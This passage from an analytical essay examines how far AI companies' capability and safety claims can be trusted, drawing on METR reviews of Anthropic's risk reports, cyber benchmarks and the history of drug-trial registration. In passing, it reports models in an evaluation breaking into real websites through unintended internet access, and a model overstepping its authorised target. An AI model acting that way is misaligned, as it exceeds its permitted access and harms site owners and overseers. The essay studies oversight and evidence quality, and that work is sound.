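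With only ten attempts, three successes could plausibly come from a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally good, and had three successes between them in ten attempts each, Mythos Preview would get all three about 10% of the time. With two equally good rivals, that falls to about 3%. So the institute's result is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the field on that network in April, but a poor guide to how far ahead it was. It also doesn't show how the model would do against a company with people watching for intruders.

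Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the companies' own tests, but much of the improvement came from benchmarks that Anthropic had not written, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

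Epoch also explained why some people had concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had two checkpoints, an early internal one and a stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some testers had used the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score, so the difference could not show up in the results. Both sides were citing accurate results under the name "Mythos Preview".

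The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase fits Anthropic's claim, but it could also come from extra searching, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Organisations that spend far more on searching will find more flaws even if the new model is no better than the old one. Separating the two effects would require testing both models on the same code with the same budget, and Epoch found no public test that did this.

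The results were less impressive for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in its code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had reportedly examined it before, so there may have been few flaws left to find. The maintainers also thought the number of false alarms was low, and Cloudflare, another organisation with access to the model, agreed.

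Anthropic's claims therefore held up to different degrees. The model found real flaws that people had missed for decades, and it was much better at writing exploits than the public models of April 2026. The claim that it found thousands of serious flaws is plausible given what partners later repaired, but the 198 reviews did not establish it. The claim that it was a leap forward in finding flaws remains unproven. Epoch thought its advantage in that task more likely came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That could still make a large practical difference, since people have to read the reports.

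The model's lead over its competitors was real but temporary. Anthropic released the modestly better Mythos 5 about two months after the announcement. Any claim that only one model can do something needs a date, because a fair comparison in April may be outdated by summer.

### A discovery with the method withheld

Anthropic published enough about Mythos Preview for outsiders to argue about it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published much less in a joint announcement on 5 December 2026. They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is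 designed to resist quantum computers.

An announcement like this would normally be almost worthless as evidence, because both companies benefit if people believe their unreleased models can do what generations of cryptographers could not, and no outsider could repeat the work. But governments had already responded to the findings. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, wrote that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA did not name the companies, but the joint statement confirmed that the agency was referring to their findings.

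A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse had less to gain from exaggerating than the companies did, and his agency employs people who can judge such work.

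This is good evidence that a real weakness exists, but it is not quite an independent replication. The British agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether his own staff had checked the mathematics, so he may have been repeating an American judgement. The two companies' separate discoveries would also be stronger evidence if both had found the same weakness, but it is unclear from their statement whether they did.

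The companies' behaviour also supports the claim. They said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, a move originally several years away. A company would be unlikely to take on that expense just to support a press release. But the British agency kept its existing timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030. This fits Whitehouse's statement that there was no immediate threat.

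Even if every official confirmation is correct, the joint statement supports only the first kind of claim, that something happened at least once. It doesn't give the number of failed attempts, or establish whether older models could have done the same or how much of the work the models did. According to the statement, researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, which could describe a model working alone overnight or experts using one as an assistant for months. The companies did not claim that only they could make such discoveries, and they warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing this research.

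Withholding the method is probably the right decision if publishing it would help attackers, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how serious a discovery is. In the same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published research describing a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers concluded the attack was not practical and did not affect today's encryption. They could assess it because the research was public. With the withheld discoveries, investors and even security experts spent days guessing how serious the problem was, while the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

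The companies could have given the public slightly more without helping attackers. For example, they could have published hashes of their written results, as Anthropic had done for Mythos Preview. Once the affected systems have been replaced and the papers can safely appear, the hashes would let outsiders confirm that the papers are the same documents the companies held when they made the announcement. The hashes would not have convinced anyone in December that the mathematics was correct.

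## What happens when a safety decision rests on the company's own evidence?

Safety decisions usually depend on what a model cannot do, so demonstrations of what it can do are not enough to support them. A company applies a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, by testing its model and comparing the result with the threshold. If the model is above the threshold, the company has to add stronger safeguards or hold the model back, and if it is below, the company can release it without them. A company that releases a model without the extra safeguards is therefore relying on a negative capability claim, a statement that the model cannot do something dangerous.

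It is much harder to show that a model will not do something than to show that it can. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it could support the "Critical" rating for cybersecurity with attacks that worked. It also reported that Astra overstepped its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test, but that result cannot rule out a failure in the next case. If a model fails in 0 of n independent cases, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that rate would pass all n cases about 5% of the time. Zero failures in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The 3/n limit applies only if real use resembles the test.

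A clumsy test harness or a refusal can also make a model fail a test it is able to pass, which makes claims about ability harder to support. Companies allow for this by testing something much easier than the dangerous task. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, even with a better coach. These tests work well while models fail them. Once models pass, the tests no longer rule anything out, but they don't establish that the models are dangerous either. The company then has to rely on weaker evidence when its models are more capable than ever.

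### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and AI research in particular. If models could do the work of Anthropic's researchers, AI progress might become extremely fast and make many other risks worse. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low" because it believed the model was far from being able to do that work.

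Anthropic's tests gave this claim little support. On one internal set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of the tests. On another, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The 0.6 threshold was only the test designer's judgement, so a score slightly above it does not show that the model had the ability, but by Anthropic's own rule the test could no longer rule it out.

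The remaining measurements were not much help. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's checks are faulty, so some of the solutions marked as failures may have been correct. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a steady pace for about a year.

The judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether improving the harness and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the published summary, none believed the model met this threshold. They said it could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

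METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed this part of the report and saw the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems. The most serious was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have obtained the same result if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%. In Anthropic's defence, replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating a whole research department, so anyone who doubts the first should doubt the second even more. But the survey didn't let staff say how strong their doubts were. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people give any percentage.

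Five of the 16 had not chosen the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to believe Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the method would bias the result even if every conversation had been neutral. If a teacher re-marks only the papers that failed, the pass rate can go up but never down. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic could not have found their mistakes by following up only on answers that implied more risk.

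One of the five never gave a new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no in its summary. METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. Even if those 15 had been a random sample of the technical staff, the result would be compatible with about 18% of the staff disagreeing.

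METR had smaller complaints about the survey's wording. The survey's title included ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the first line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff who read this knew which answer the company expected. METR also doubted, based on its own randomised trials with software developers, that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them.

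On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. The first correction was to make clear that one participant had never directly answered. The second was to restore the word "modest", which the report had dropped, since the survey had asked about modest improvements to the harness. The omission made the finding sound stronger than it was, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would be. METR advised readers to use the review of the report as it stood, which included the miscounted answer among the significant problems.

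The argument would still have been flawed after the corrections. Anthropic had treated full automation of AI research as the danger, but METR pointed out that progress could become much faster without it. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields, such as weapons research, without explaining why AI research would be automated first.

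METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this conclusion largely on evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

A company cannot use months of public experience to decide whether to release a model, because that experience comes only after the release. It never gets such evidence about a model it keeps for internal use. Anthropic turned out to be right about Opus 4.6, but it would have needed better evidence to know that in February.

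### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next assessment also depended on a survey. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported in April that the model made staff about four times as productive. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" was a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress, which it estimated would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

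Whether that is right depends on what "four times as productive" means. Redwood's post took one natural meaning, that AI was as useful as having every employee work at four times the speed. It then assumed that research progress grows with the speed of labour raised to the power of 0.55, because experiments also need computing power, which had not grown. It also assumed that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. On those assumptions, the overall pace would be

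⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

times the old one, and staff would need to work only about 5.3 times as fast to double it. Anthropic's estimate implied a figure of about 40.

Redwood's best guess was that AI was worth a speed-up of only about 1.55 times, and it did not conclude that Anthropic was near its threshold. It suspected that the survey had mostly reflected respondents' general impressions. Redwood's exponent was also a guess, and it accepted that other values were plausible. But Anthropic had published neither the survey question nor the reasoning behind its tenfold estimate, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was far below the threshold or close to it.

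Anthropic also argued that any AI contribution to Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement came from the earlier models that helped build it, not from Mythos Preview itself. Redwood objected in its post that this reasoning was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

By the time of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic had added a more detailed threshold to its policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), summarises it. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly explains the increase. The August report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, described a doubling as a potential early warning rather than evidence that the danger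 had arrived.

Anthropic had also built a harder test, CoBench, in which models diagnose the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic estimated that a model would need 85% to replace its research staff. This test was at least hard enough for a model to fail. But the 85% threshold was again the company's own judgement, and in February the company had not changed its conclusion when a score exceeded its chosen limit.

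The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR estimated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

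METR was right. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the likely error in such an estimate. If the standard error were 0.3, for example, an estimate of 1.97 would leave about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough to make it negligible. The public wording accurately gave the company's best guess but left out its doubts. A reader would have concluded that Anthropic was below its threshold, when Anthropic itself thought it might not be. Admitting the uncertainty would probably not have taught competitors anything.

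METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The threshold mattered because Anthropic planned to complete several safeguards by the time its models reached it, including logging all critical AI development, analysing the logs for security threats, and ambitious projects to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. A company that judges its models to be slightly below a threshold gives itself more time to finish such work.

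Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November, it said in its S-1 (the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who had not worked on METR's investigation, argued that Anthropic had already met it. She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress had roughly doubled. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

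The policy allowed Anthropic to rely on expectation, which is sensible for an early warning because a company that waits for proof that progress has doubled will get the warning late. But the same rule had been in force since July. By August, Anthropic's estimate was just under 2 and its models were still improving, so it could arguably have made the same declaration then.

### Ratings that depend on noticing

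The August report also corrected a rating from February, when Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating depended partly on classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, noted that Anthropic had since discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company retroactively raised the rating to "low".

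The February rating therefore rested on a second negative claim, that nothing important was wrong with the safeguards. A company's report that it has seen no sign of danger is good evidence only if the company would have noticed the signs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its mistake, but the mistake had gone unnoticed for most of a year. Mowshowitz similarly questioned the company's confidence that its monitoring would catch a model behaving dangerously. Models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

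Outsiders can do little to check a company's safety claims about a model it never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2, its most capable model. METR had relied on months of public use to accept the February conclusion about Opus 4.6, and Model 2 will have no comparable record.

### Three companies' reports on biological and chemical risks

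Other companies besides Anthropic also make negative claims that are hard to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers scored each report's description of its chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know about such tests.

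| Report | Applicable criteria met at least partly | An omission that matters |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | How an easier answer format affected the virology score |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | At most 11 of 23 on any test | A sample question from a private test on biological weapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Human experts' scores |

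Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When the researchers added scores for human experts, the model outperformed them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was not quite fair to the experts, who had answered a harder version of the test. Even so, matching experts suggests a very different level of risk from improving on an earlier model.

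The format OpenAI used for a virology test probably hid an improvement from o1 to the newer o3. Both models scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick one correct answer from a list, which looked reassuring because it suggested that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI's report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

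Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them. A reader could not tell whether a high score meant the model remembered facts or could plan the steps of making a weapon. Companies have good reasons to keep such questions secret, but they can publish one example with the dangerous details removed, as OpenAI had done in earlier work.

All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None fully described elicitation or specified which combination of results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest because it published thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how many thresholds, or which ones, a model would have to cross before the company changed its conclusion. This omission mattered in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 crossed the 0.6 limit and Anthropic turned to a survey.

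The comparison has limits. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they used it to grade reports published before its first version came out. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing. They also thought that reporting had become more detailed over the years, so current reports may do better. But they chose these three reports for being among the most detailed available. Some other companies published too little about their biological tests to score, or no report at all.

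### Why most of the known faults are Anthropic's

Anthropic's arguments have more documented faults than its competitors', partly because Anthropic let outsiders examine them. People outside the company learned about the missing survey answer and the more doubtful private estimate only because METR saw the unpublished material. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). METR called the access that Anthropic offered for its later study of research speed "unprecedented" (quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

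METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against the companies' interests. METR made its own assessment of this one risk and did not check the arguments each company uses to justify its releases. Few errors are known in OpenAI's and Google's arguments, but this is weak evidence that they are sounder than Anthropic's, because few people have been able to look for errors in them.

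Anthropic also kept some control over what METR could publish. It had the right to veto the review of the February report, but didn't use it or remove anything. The same terms applied to a lighter review of another part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and Anthropic again removed nothing.

These reviews also came after the decisions they examined. METR tests some models before release, but those tests may not cover the decision itself. In September, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5 after 10 business days of access. It said it had collected evidence on the model's ability to do AI research, and that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

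## How did medicine deal with companies that test their own products, and would it work for AI?

Drug companies also test the products they sell, and for decades they were largely free to choose which results doctors saw. Journals and governments have since taken away much of that freedom, and researchers have measured what changed. Their findings are a useful guide to whether similar rules would make AI companies' claims more trustworthy.

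Antidepressants provide the clearest evidence of the original problem, because two sets of records cover the same trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever they found, but doctors learn about the drug mainly from journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journal record for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients.

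| The FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

In the published reports, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared favourable to the drug. The FDA, which also reviewed the unpublished trials, judged only 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The published reports also exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 32% overall, and by 69% for the worst-affected drug.

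Publishing the 22 missing negative trials accurately would have lowered the share of favourable reports from 94% to 66%. The rest of the gap came from the 11 negative trials that were published as positive. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* (2018) examined a larger set of 105 trials and shows how this can happen. The published reports of ten negative trials left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the primary outcome with a secondary one. The primary outcome is the measure that researchers name beforehand as the main test of the treatment, and replacing it without saying so is called outcome switching. Readers of the journals could not detect it without the FDA's files.

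Outcome switching works because a trial measures many things, and one of them may look good by luck even if the drug does nothing. So a company whose trial failed often still has a good result to promote.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. AI companies publish most of their results on their own websites, so when a result is missing, the company alone is responsible.

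Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). It found that studies sponsored by a drug or device maker were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of independently funded studies favour a product, about 64% of sponsored ones do.

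The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment. Cochrane concluded that the industry had a bias that the standard checks miss. Companies may also pay mostly for trials they expect to succeed, which would produce some of the same pattern. Either way, readers could not have found the skew by checking the quality of one study at a time, and they could not find a similar skew in a launch table of well-run tests by checking each test.

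The review had much less evidence on side effects, which are the closer parallel to AI safety tests. Only four papers compared them between sponsored and other studies, too few to establish whether sponsored studies understate harm.

### From a voluntary list to a legal duty

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, but in 2004 registration was still largely voluntary and registers held only a small proportion of trials. That year, the editors of 11 medical journals, including *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient (International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, *Clinical Trial Registration*, 2004). The rule covered trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had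 until 13 September 2005 to register.

An entry had to include the hypothesis, the treatments being compared, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients, the key dates and the source of funding. Once an entry is public, anyone can see that results are missing if a company hides a bad trial, and can compare the two versions if it switches outcomes.

The editors expected companies to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors. They did not deny these drawbacks, but replied that greater public confidence would make up for them. AI companies would face the same drawbacks.

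Journals could refuse papers but could not make companies write them, so Congress passed a law in 2007 that required companies to register more kinds of trial and to post summary results, including side effects, for some of them. According to *History, Policies, and Laws*, a page on ClinicalTrials.gov, the penalties included fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal research grants. HHS, the US health department, says companies had to register trials from December 2007, post results for approved products from September 2008, and report certain side effects from September 2009.

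A register still contains only what the company enters. The FDA can require more because it decides whether the company may sell the drug. It sees the protocol, the detailed plan for the trial, and receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can redo the planned analysis. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (2008) notes that this process leaves companies less room to manipulate the analysis. That is also why Turner and colleagues could treat the FDA's verdicts as the correct ones.

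### What happened after registration

Heart disease trials provide striking evidence that registration works. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

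Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have looked positive, and the fall in positive results might have been small.

Kaplan and Irvin said that they could not show that registration caused the fall, and other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and NHLBI had become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out the possibility that later trials were harder tests because they compared the drugs with effective treatments, since about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods.

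Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list first received funding before 2000, the year the register opened, which suggests another reason for caution. Registration probably came too late to affect the design of many of these trials, although it could still have stopped researchers from changing the main outcome at the end.

The outcomes that trials measured also changed. About 16 of the 30 early trials measured indirect signs of health, such as blood pressure or artery width, which are often easier to improve than survival, compared with only 4 of the later 25. This change does not explain most of the fall, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

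Most very large trials don't find a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 such trials favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. So registration probably contributed to the fall in the share of heart trials that found a benefit, but nobody can say how much.

The antidepressant records allow a cleaner check, because the FDA's files show what each trial found. In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared those files with journal articles for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with about one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much as they had the older drugs'.

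The 2022 follow-up also lists which trials were publicly registered. Eight of the 15 negative trials were, and all eight were published in journals, although two of the reports made the drug look better than the FDA had found it. Of the seven unregistered negative trials, six were never published in a journal. This is what we would expect if registration makes it hard for companies to leave trials unpublished but does less to stop them from misreporting the results. But the numbers are very small, five of the six unpublished trials were of a single drug, and the unregistered trials may be older.

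### Nobody compared the two versions

Registration cannot prevent outcome switching unless somebody compares the paper with the register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. Even so, 58 of the trials (87%) needed a correction.

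That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to require a correction. Problems with primary outcomes were rarer but more serious. The papers correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes, and 13 trials left out at least one altogether. The papers also included 365 new outcomes without labeling them as new.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although their editors had signed the 2004 statement on registration. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Checking a trial had taken the researchers between one and seven hours, so the journals could have done the checks themselves.

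Companies also do not fully comply with the duty to post results. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, the results appeared later than the law's one-year limit, though a few extremely late studies could raise the average even if most were on time. More encouragingly, RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reported that companies had completed the follow-up studies the FDA assigned at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs with such assignments, and had published most of the results.

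Enforcement is hard to see from outside because the FDA does not publicly track overdue trials. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, tracks them instead. At $10,000 a day, fines for a result that is a year late could cost a company $3.65 million. The FDA does take some action, such as sending letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October over unreported results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

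Medicine's experience therefore supports registration, but mostly as one part of a system. The register let people see which trials were missing, but they often needed the FDA's files to find out what those trials had shown. Finding switched outcomes also required people willing to check every paper against its plan.

### A registration plan for AI tests

AI companies could preregister their tests in much the same way, by recording in public beforehand what they will measure and how they will judge it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, have written the most detailed proposal. It divides a test into six phases:

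1. decide what the test is for and what would count as success;
2. choose the tasks, the measures and the method of analysis;
3. write a plan and file it in a repository that stamps it with the date;
4. run a small pilot, then collect the full data;
5. carry out the planned analysis, plus any extra analysis that seems useful;
6. publish or archive a report that explains every departure from the plan.

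Preregistration lets testers change the plan as long as they say so, which answers the common objection that it prevents researchers from following up surprises. Another objection is that it takes too much work. Carro and colleagues reply that it mostly means doing the same work earlier, and that a team that plans its analysis early is less likely to discover after an expensive test that it collected too little data.

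The proposal's weakness is that the filed plan may stay private. A private plan with a reliable date can expose outcome switching if the company later publishes it, but it can't reveal missing results if outsiders don't know the plan exists. A company could file ten private plans, run ten tests, and publish only the plan and results of the test that went well. ClinicalTrials.gov avoids this by listing each registered trial publicly from the start.

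Few AI testers seem to preregister. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmark records, and none linked to a preregistration. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the researchers created the field for such links themselves, and because the records describe benchmarks, while a preregistration would normally cover one test of particular models.

Some organisations have begun to use or recommend preregistration, though none of this obliges a company to register anything. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration and that guidance published by the research organisation RAND recommends it. According to a project page on the funding site Manifund, a January draft from the US standards agency NIST compares fixing test criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

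### Cheap runs and moving checkpoints

A drug trial takes years and involves patients, hospitals and ethics committees, so a company would struggle to run one in secret. An AI company can repeat a test overnight without anyone outside knowing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that each extra run costs little, so searching for a favourable set-up can become routine and largely invisible. Combining ten prompts, five checkpoints and four temperature settings gives 200 versions of one test.

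A company could not sensibly register every run, because its engineers test checkpoints constantly during training to check progress, and a register with thousands of such entries would be useless to readers. The natural solution is to register only the final safety tests, the ones it will use to justify a release. In medicine, the editors' 2004 rule drew a similar line by exempting early trials of how the body handles a drug or how toxic it is. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest deciding in advance which tests to use for guiding development and which for evaluating the finished model.

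A company could still run its final test privately, see a good result, register the test and then run it again for the record. The registration date is useful only if the result could not have existed by then. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows one way to guarantee this. On 25 March 2026, the researchers filed a plan that fixed the data, 11 configurations and the rules for excluding answers. They planned to test mid-tier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that did not exist yet. Six models later qualified, and the researchers tested them as planned.

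The same method works when checkpoints change. Before a company knows which checkpoint it will release, it can register a rule, such as "the checkpoint we intend to release", and then add that checkpoint's hash just before the test. If it trains the model more after the test, the released model's hash will differ from the registered one, and the company will have to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies.

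A developer usually has earlier checkpoints of the same model to rehearse on, so it also needs test questions that it has not seen. An outside organisation could write them and hand them over only after the company has registered its plan. Once the company has seen the questions, they lose much of their value, because it can use them to improve its next attempt. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, barred its researchers from tuning a later version on test data they had already revealed and then presenting the new score as independent confirmation. The researchers also limited the number of changes they could make to the system and kept every failed attempt. Under such a rule, a company that releases models often would have to keep paying for new questions, which is probably the largest cost of registration.

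### Secret questions and short deadlines

Publishing a plan could also leak test questions, which would spoil the test, and questions about biological weapons could help somebody build one. A company can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the plan until release, as Anthropic did with its reports on unrepaired software flaws.

If a company published the hash of a pass mark alone, anyone could discover the pass mark by hashing 0%, 1%, 2% and so on until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it.

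Sealing the plan also removes most of the worry about competitors, who would learn that the company was testing something but not what. The entry still needs a fixed opening date, or a company could keep the plan sealed forever whenever it disliked the result.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and Google's researchers had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of November. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is unsuitable for very short deadlines or for routine tests with well-understood methods. They also wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory has to do.

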